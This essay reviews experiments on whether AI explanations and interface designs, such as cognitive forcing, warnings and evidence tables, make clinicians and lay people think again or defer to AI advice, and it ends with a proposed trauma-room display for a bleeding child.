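In the 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues used photographs of skin to test whether AI recommendations make people think again or simply defer. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the preprint, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same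 main results from the published version.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI's answer, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Everyone saw how confident the AI was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

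| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if it made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it. It still improved accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer and confidence alone, because the AI was right five times out of six.

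These figures also give a rough idea of when a written explanation is worth adding. With the explanation, people gained 4.8 more points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 more when it was wrong, compared with seeing only the answer and confidence. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the explanation would be worth adding as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

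The wrong explanations were persuasive, although they rarely described anything completely absent from the photograph. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. Its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign for melanoma but also occurs in some harmless moles. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Such explanations contain few claims that a reader could check against the photograph.

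### Whether physicians resisted the wrong answers

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, without a list of answers or any information about the patient. Without AI help, their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while seeing a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. This difference was not statistically significant, so the written explanation may not have been any less helpful.

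Wrong answers from the AI barely affected the physicians' accuracy. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. Mastrianni and colleagues give the same reason for recommendations provoking thought.

However, the physicians' accuracy was already very low, so wrong diagnoses from the AI could reduce it only slightly. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have kept the same score. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to know how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

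Their measure of deference has a related weakness. It classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was also right. Each physician saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two photographs about 78% of the time without any influence from the AI. The researchers also found more deferential people among 320 medical students than among the physicians, which they interpret as a benefit of experience. But students who know less about skin disease would miss more of these photographs anyway, so part of the difference may reflect knowledge rather than independence from the AI.

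Written explanations did help the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows when she might be wrong can ask for a second opinion or order a test. The experiment allowed neither, so it could not show whether this improvement would have led to better care.

Columbia DBMI emphasises that the physicians' resistance was weaker when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. They were then more likely to be classed as deferential, and written explanations produced the largest increase, 19 percentage points. But their final accuracy was about the same in either order. The two orders also differed in that physicians who saw the AI's answer first made their final decision with it hidden.

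### Reasoning steps and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The brief answers averaged 63 words and gave little or no reasoning, while the longer formats averaged about 200 words.

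| | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

For the list, the accuracy and the last column refer to the top diagnosis. The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

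Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong. The last column supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the brief answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with either step-by-step reasoning or the brief answer. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct diagnoses more convincing. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, radiologists followed the two formats about equally often. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation contained errors, they followed step-by-step reasoning 94.0% of the time and the brief answer 81.2% of the time. Flawed reasoning did not put them off in those cases, although the diagnosis they trusted was correct.

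The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning changed its diagnoses, so it was wrong on four of the 20 cases in this format, compared with five with the brief answer and seven with the list. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but they point out that this excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

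The result for the list is surprising because the list gave radiologists alternatives to consider. One patient with a mass in a blind eye and more masses in her liver had a melanoma of the eye. Both other formats mentioned melanoma as a possibility, but the list left it out and put a different kind of cancer first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. If so, a list can narrow a reader's thinking as much as a single answer does.

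However, the 80% figure may exaggerate the harm of lists, because some radiologists might have made the same mistakes alone. The wrong cases also differed between formats, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

Deferring would have been a good strategy in this experiment. A radiologist who copied every step-by-step diagnosis would have been right 80% of the time, and the AI alone beat every group of radiologists. In the sepsis experiment, copying every recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. How sensible it looks to follow advice therefore depends on how good the advice was in each study.

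### Mixed results across 45 studies

Wider research on explanations is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In some studies, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice, while in others an explanation of wrong advice lowered their trust in it.

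*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that an explanation can weaken judgement people already have. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance overall but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none.

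Findings on expertise are also mixed. In the review, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more and two that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues think this is partly because experts accept less advice, whether good or bad, which protects them from some bad recommendations but makes them miss some good ones. It is also unclear whether people should see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. The review includes only one study that tested this, in which clinicians did better when they saw the recommendation first.

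The review also reports that, in real hospital use, clinicians have rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. A conflict may therefore lead a clinician to dismiss the advice without deferring or thinking again, a response that neither side of the disagreement predicts.

Few of the 45 studies could have shown whether people thought again or simply deferred. Most measured whether clinicians got the answer right, and only two specifically measured agreement with wrong advice. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and most concerned diagnosis. The review found one study that compared instructions with neutral descriptions, the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues. It measured how far people followed the AI, not whether the AI made them reconsider.

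### Separating rethinking from deference

A better test could build on the sepsis grid. Physicians would write down a plan and then see one of four screens. The first would recommend a treatment, the second would summarise the facts that favour that treatment without naming it, the third would only ask them to reconsider, and the fourth would add nothing. The software would log whether they reopened the patient's chart before making a final decision, because unsafe advice did not prompt physicians in the eye-tracking experiment to return to the chart.

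The researchers would vary the quality of the recommendation. When it was bad, the best treatment would lie between the physician's plan and the recommendation for some patients, and in the opposite direction from the recommendation for others. Physicians who defer would move to the recommended treatment in both situations. Those who drift towards any advice would choose better treatments in the first and worse ones in the second. Only physicians who had thought again would tend to find the best treatment in both, usually after looking at the chart again.

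The request to reconsider would show whether the content of a recommendation matters. If the request improved decisions as much as a recommendation did, the benefit would come from the interruption, and a hospital could get that benefit without risking bad advice. If the summary worked as well as the recommendation, then facts that count against a physician's plan would be enough to make her think again. Writing down a plan may itself encourage thought, so half the physicians would need to skip that step. For that half, researchers could compare only final decisions, but those decisions would be closer to the ones made on a ward, where the advice may appear before the doctor has a plan.

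## Displays that prompt people to question summaries and recommendations

Forcing a doctor to pause may help when the system wrongly recommends "Give blood", but it won't reveal that the patient's pulse is rising if the summary says only "Pulse 138". Designers therefore need different remedies for wrong recommendations and misleading summaries.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" makes a clinician stop and think before settling on an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it to reduce over-reliance on AI and tested three designs. In one, people chose an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, then could revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing an image. In the third, they saw the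 suggestion only if they clicked a button, a design chosen partly because unrequested advice can provoke reactance.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained its suggestions. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

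| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but it restored less than half of the accuracy that people lost because of wrong suggestions. In meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with cognitive forcing found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI.

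Over all the meals, cognitive forcing was no better than showing the AI's suggestion immediately. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source of carbohydrate about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. If those rates held for other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance. Forcing might still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if the errors it prevented were much more serious than the ones it caused.

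Participants found the forcing designs more complex than an immediate suggestion, but not more difficult. They trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use the system slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, because people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Part of that relationship may have little to do with the design, since people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it whatever the design.

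The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among people who scored high on this trait, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of finding the main source of carbohydrate.

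The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a hospital would have to choose between them on practical grounds. A 30-second wait would have used up all the time participants in the trauma experiment had after the recording ended. Showing advice only on request adds no delay in an emergency, but a doctor who is confident in a bad plan may never ask for it.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation can also anchor people to their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered before seeing the recommendation and were more likely to change their answer when they had more time. In another experiment, on choosing medication under time pressure, people answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, and were about as accurate. None of these participants were experts in the task, but the results suggest that a rushed doctor who has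 to commit to a plan first may stick to it.

Later research has found resistance among clinicians too. Mastrianni and colleagues report that users in clinical and non-clinical settings considered systems with cognitive forcing less useful. Ophthalmologists in one study disliked having to justify some of their decisions because it added steps to their work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance or reduce trust.

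### Questions and contrasts in place of assertions

Readers can accept a finished explanation without reasoning for themselves. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tried to prevent this by having an AI phrase its explanations as questions. People judged logic more accurately with these questions than with explanations that stated causes.

For the injured girl, an ordinary explanation might read, "She may be bleeding, because her pulse is rising." A question could read, "Her pulse has risen since the ambulance crew took it. What could explain that?" The doctor might think of bleeding, pain or fright, and then look for signs that distinguish them.

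Questions can also steer a doctor. "Is she awake and talking?" would draw attention to a reassuring fact without stating a conclusion, so software that chose only such questions would have the same fault as the calm summary. Questions also take time to answer, and a team with a deteriorating patient may resent them. The experiment asked people to judge whether arguments were logical, which differs from deciding about a patient, so it doesn't show that questions would improve decisions about blood.

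Another design addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the software estimated a person's likely answer and explained how the AI's reasoning differed. The girl's doctor might read, "You may want to wait because her blood pressure is normal, but a bleeding child can keep a normal blood pressure for some time." These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than explanations that covered only the AI's reasoning, without making their decisions less accurate.

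This design saves time because the doctor doesn't have to enter a plan before the software can challenge it. However, the software has to predict her plan. If she already intends to give blood, an explanation of why she shouldn't wait doesn't challenge her plan and wastes her time.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less time to use than any of these designs, because people can read it in seconds. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. They classified 60 images with suggestions from a biased AI, which repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, then 25 alone. The last 25 showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

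In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no figure. Stating the error rate did more than stating the accuracy rate to reduce both over-reliance and the bias that students carried into the second part. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced this carried-over bias.

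In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

These experiments can't show how much good advice a warning might cause people to reject. Participants only had to compare two colours, which people in an earlier study had done well without AI, so the suggestions could do little to help. The girl's doctor, however, might need help to recognise internal bleeding, and a warning could lead her to reject a correct recommendation. Vicente and Matute also cite research in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after learning how accurate it was, whether the figure emphasised its successes or its failures.

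A summary could carry a similar warning, such as "This summary may leave out important findings." Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which warnings led people to search more thoroughly when search results were biased. Warnings might also help with summaries, which can mislead through selection and order as biased search results do. But the warning wouldn't identify what was missing, so the girl's doctor would still have to read the whole record to find the rise in her pulse.

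### Listing what is missing

Mastrianni and colleagues suggested displaying information the team has not yet collected, but they did not test the idea. For the injured girl, the display would add a row reading "Abdominal scan: not done".

To produce that row, the software needs a list of the findings that matter for the decision. A structured display could have a fixed list for abdominal injuries. Software that writes prose would need a similar list, because a record may not mention a scan that nobody has ordered.

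A list of uncollected information doesn't show which recorded information the summary omits. The ambulance crew had already measured the girl's pulse, so the list wouldn't include the missing trend. If there were two earlier readings, the software could print "2 earlier pulse readings not shown" beside the latest value. The doctor would then know that they existed and where to find them.

The main drawback is clutter. The physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed wanted a clean and concise display, and a long list of tests that nobody has done could hide the one that matters. A team might also delay treatment while it fills in the gaps. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing how likely each piece of missing information is to change the recommendation, how long it would take to get, and how the patient might change in the meantime. That would help the team decide whether to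 wait, but it would add three more AI estimates that could be wrong.

### Taking readers back to the source

Links from each statement to its source are meant to expose invented or distorted facts. The doctor could click on "severe pain" and see whether the nurse had written that. A link can also reveal an omission if it opens more than the quoted fact. Clicking on "Pulse 138" could open a chart of all the girl's pulse readings, where the doctor would immediately see the rise. But the prose summary doesn't mention a scan, so the doctor has nothing to click on that would reveal that it is missing.

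Warren et al. and Chanda et al. tested sources for an AI's answers, while the heart failure summaries had no clickable links. These studies therefore do not show whether links would help a doctor find faults in a summary that gives no answer.

Showing the source before the summary is meant to stop the summary from shaping how people read the source. In the Amazon experiment, summaries influenced shoppers less when they had already read the reviews. But while a shopper can read four reviews in a minute, a doctor might need an hour to read a patient's record. If she has to read it all first, the summary saves her almost no time. A compromise would be to show her a few pieces of raw information first, such as the latest vital signs and the most recent note. This idea extends the Amazon result but hasn't been tested, and it would help only if the software picked the right pieces.

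Marking uncertain statements is meant to help readers notice when a summary has dropped a qualification, as in "No bruising seen" when nobody had removed the girl's clothing. The evidence for it is discouraging, though it also comes from studies of recommendations and other AI answers rather than summaries. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and these participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In Warren and colleagues' study, explaining the AI's uncertainty did not significantly change how often people relied on wrong verdicts.

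A percentage may be the wrong way to show uncertainty in a summary. "No bruising seen, clothing not removed" gives a doctor the reason for doubt and an obvious way to resolve it, unlike "No bruising seen (70% confidence)". Including the detail about clothing also restores what the record said, so the software doesn't have to estimate its own uncertainty.

Showing a second summary with a different emphasis would let readers see what the first one emphasises. The girl's doctor could see the version that opens with "awake and talking" beside the one that opens with the blow to the abdomen. If the two seemed to support different decisions, the doctor would have a reason to open the record.

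Showing two summaries side by side would double the reading and may suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced when it isn't, much as the AI summaries in Govers and colleagues' study made polarised discussions look balanced. Both summaries could also leave out the same information, since the same software would write them from the same record. The Amazon and health search experiments on slanted summaries don't show whether the idea works, because each person read only one summary of a given product or issue.

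### Setting the AI's view beside the clinician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested software that shows doctors where the AI's reasoning differs from theirs, which a recommendation alone doesn't do. The software, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, combined the doctor's diagnoses and its own in one table. The table showed who had suggested each diagnosis and included a brief critique with the evidence for and against it. Doctors could then discuss the case with the AI.

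In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Forty-three first answered each case alone, using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave their answers to the AI and either revised or kept them. The other 27 used the AI from the start. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

The physicians who first answered alone scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's output. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results, though the paper's abstract gives 90%.

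These gains don't show that the side-by-side table helped. Both groups had access to it, so the same AI was never tested without the table. The software also failed to produce the table in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from having a second try, since no group revised its answers without AI.

Everett and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial in which physicians used an ordinary version of GPT-4 on the same cases and did not significantly improve. They attribute the difference to their design. But the two trials had different participants, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

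The trial gives little support for making physicians decide first. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, and physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI did better on these cases than the physicians, so the more its advice influenced them, the higher their scores would tend to be. A less accurate AI might reverse the result.

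Even this AI sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among those who answered before consulting it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 afterwards.

Asking the physician first also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI had received the physician's answers along with the case, and instructing it to disregard them did not always work. A display meant to reveal disagreement is much less useful if the AI has already adopted the physician's view. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers.

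Nearly all the physicians enjoyed using the software (96% in one group and 98% in the other), so a display that challenges people doesn't have to be unpopular. But they had volunteered for a study of AI and may have liked the software more than their colleagues would. They also averaged more than ten minutes per case, which is too long for a team treating a bleeding child.

### Chat, visual and voice formats

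People may scrutinise the same information more or less closely depending on its format. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) explored this in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* by asking 12 US clinicians to think aloud while using a chatbot on two complex cases. Because the study was small and qualitative, it can suggest why clinicians scrutinise some formats more closely, but it can't measure the effect on their decisions.

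In 86% of the observed encounters, the clinicians used the chatbot to find facts such as doses, and in 70% they scanned its answer for a particular word or number. One was "just looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". Someone who reads a summary this way will probably notice the facts that support their plan and miss the ones that count against it.

Five of the clinicians were instead told to write a note to an imaginary specialist, summarising the case and asking a question, and then give it to the chatbot. They read the response more critically than the clinicians who used the chatbot freely, checking whether the AI had identified the main problem and whether its advice suited the patient. Writing a note resembles deciding first, because the clinician has to form her own view of the case before seeing the AI's response. But the two groups were different people, and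 the note-writers had more guidance, so the note may not explain the whole difference.

Rahdari and colleagues also showed clinicians 14 visual designs for presenting the AI's advice. Clinicians liked tables, cards and scores that let them compare everything at once, and diagrams that showed why the AI had ruled out some options. They criticised the reasoning in these designs more readily than in the chatbot's long explanations, which they mostly skipped.

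However, part of the appeal was speed. One clinician liked being able to "immediately know what it's pushing me toward", which is a good reason to prefer a display but not a sign of scrutiny. Clinicians also rejected confidence percentages, and one said that 63% didn't correspond to any decision they make. They wanted a clear answer, which makes over-reliance easy.

Designs that hid information behind clicks or zooming were unpopular because they made it harder to compare findings. Source links have the same problem, since a doctor who dislikes opening panels may never open the chart of the girl's pulse. A small chart that is always visible would suit the doctor better.

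The clinicians discussed a voice format in interviews but did not try one. They saw value in software that listens and takes notes. Spoken advice seemed less suitable because people can't skim it or look back. In a trauma room, it would also compete with the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings, which the team leader already has to follow by ear.

### Reworking the injured girl's display

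Suppose the first version of the girl's display shows the recommendation "Give blood" as soon as the software produces it. The familiar table of flags and trends appears below it, with a row each for her pulse, blood pressure, consciousness and abdomen.

A reworked version could start without the recommendation and sort the findings by what they suggest:

| Suggests giving blood | Suggests waiting | Not yet known |
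|---|---|---|
| Fell onto handlebars, abdominal pain | Awake and talking | Abdominal scan: not done |
| Pulse 138 and rising (pain or fright can also raise it) | Blood pressure 104/62, steady (can stay normal early in a bleed) | Bruising: none seen, clothing not removed |

The doctor then taps "give blood", "wait" or "undecided". If she taps "wait", a second table appears:

| Your plan | AI recommendation | Main difference |
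|---|---|---|
| Wait for the scan | Give blood | The AI gives more weight to the rising pulse |

The column of unknowns is the least demanding change. It takes a few seconds to read and shows the doctor that she could next order the scan and look under the girl's clothing. It is worth keeping while the team has time to act on it. If the girl's blood pressure collapses and she can't safely go for a scan, the scan row should disappear, because a reminder to get one would only distract the team.

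Sorting the evidence, an approach adapted from Miller's evaluative AI, is meant to stop the doctor from noticing only the facts that support her first idea. Mastrianni and colleagues included a similar layout among the mock-ups they showed to nine emergency physicians. Six preferred mock-ups that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, and the final displays highlighted both. The reworked version therefore keeps the changes over time and could show abnormal values in colour.

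Sorting also has risks. The software decides which column each fact belongs in, so the layout contains a judgement that the doctor may not notice. She might also judge by the number of entries in each column, although a rising pulse may matter more than everything in the next column. The notes in brackets are meant to make her consider how strong each piece of evidence is, but they give her more to read. When a child is deteriorating and the findings no longer conflict, a plain list of abnormal values is quicker to read and leaves out nothing important.

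Delaying the recommendation lets the doctor form her own view first and then compare it with the software's. In the trauma experiment, some participants corrected mistakes when a late recommendation contradicted them. But in about half of all decisions, participants had chosen their first answer before hearing any examination findings. By the time a late recommendation arrives, a real team may already be preparing blood that the child doesn't need. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an earlier recommendation is more likely to influence the team but less likely to be accurate, because the software has less information.

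The delay therefore needs a limit. The recommendation could appear after a few seconds even if the doctor hasn't tapped anything, and immediately if the girl's blood pressure drops below a set level. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have to come before the first decision when slow decisions are putting patients at risk. The doctor then loses some protection against bad advice, but waiting for her to form her own view could do the girl more harm.

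The reworked display is an illustration, and nobody has tested this combination of changes. A trial that compared only the old and new displays would have the same weakness as Everett and colleagues' trial, because it couldn't show which change had helped. Researchers would need to test versions with one change each and include some cases in which the recommendation was wrong or the summary left out an important finding. They would also need to record how long each decision took, because a display that led to more correct decisions could still harm patients if blood reached them too late.
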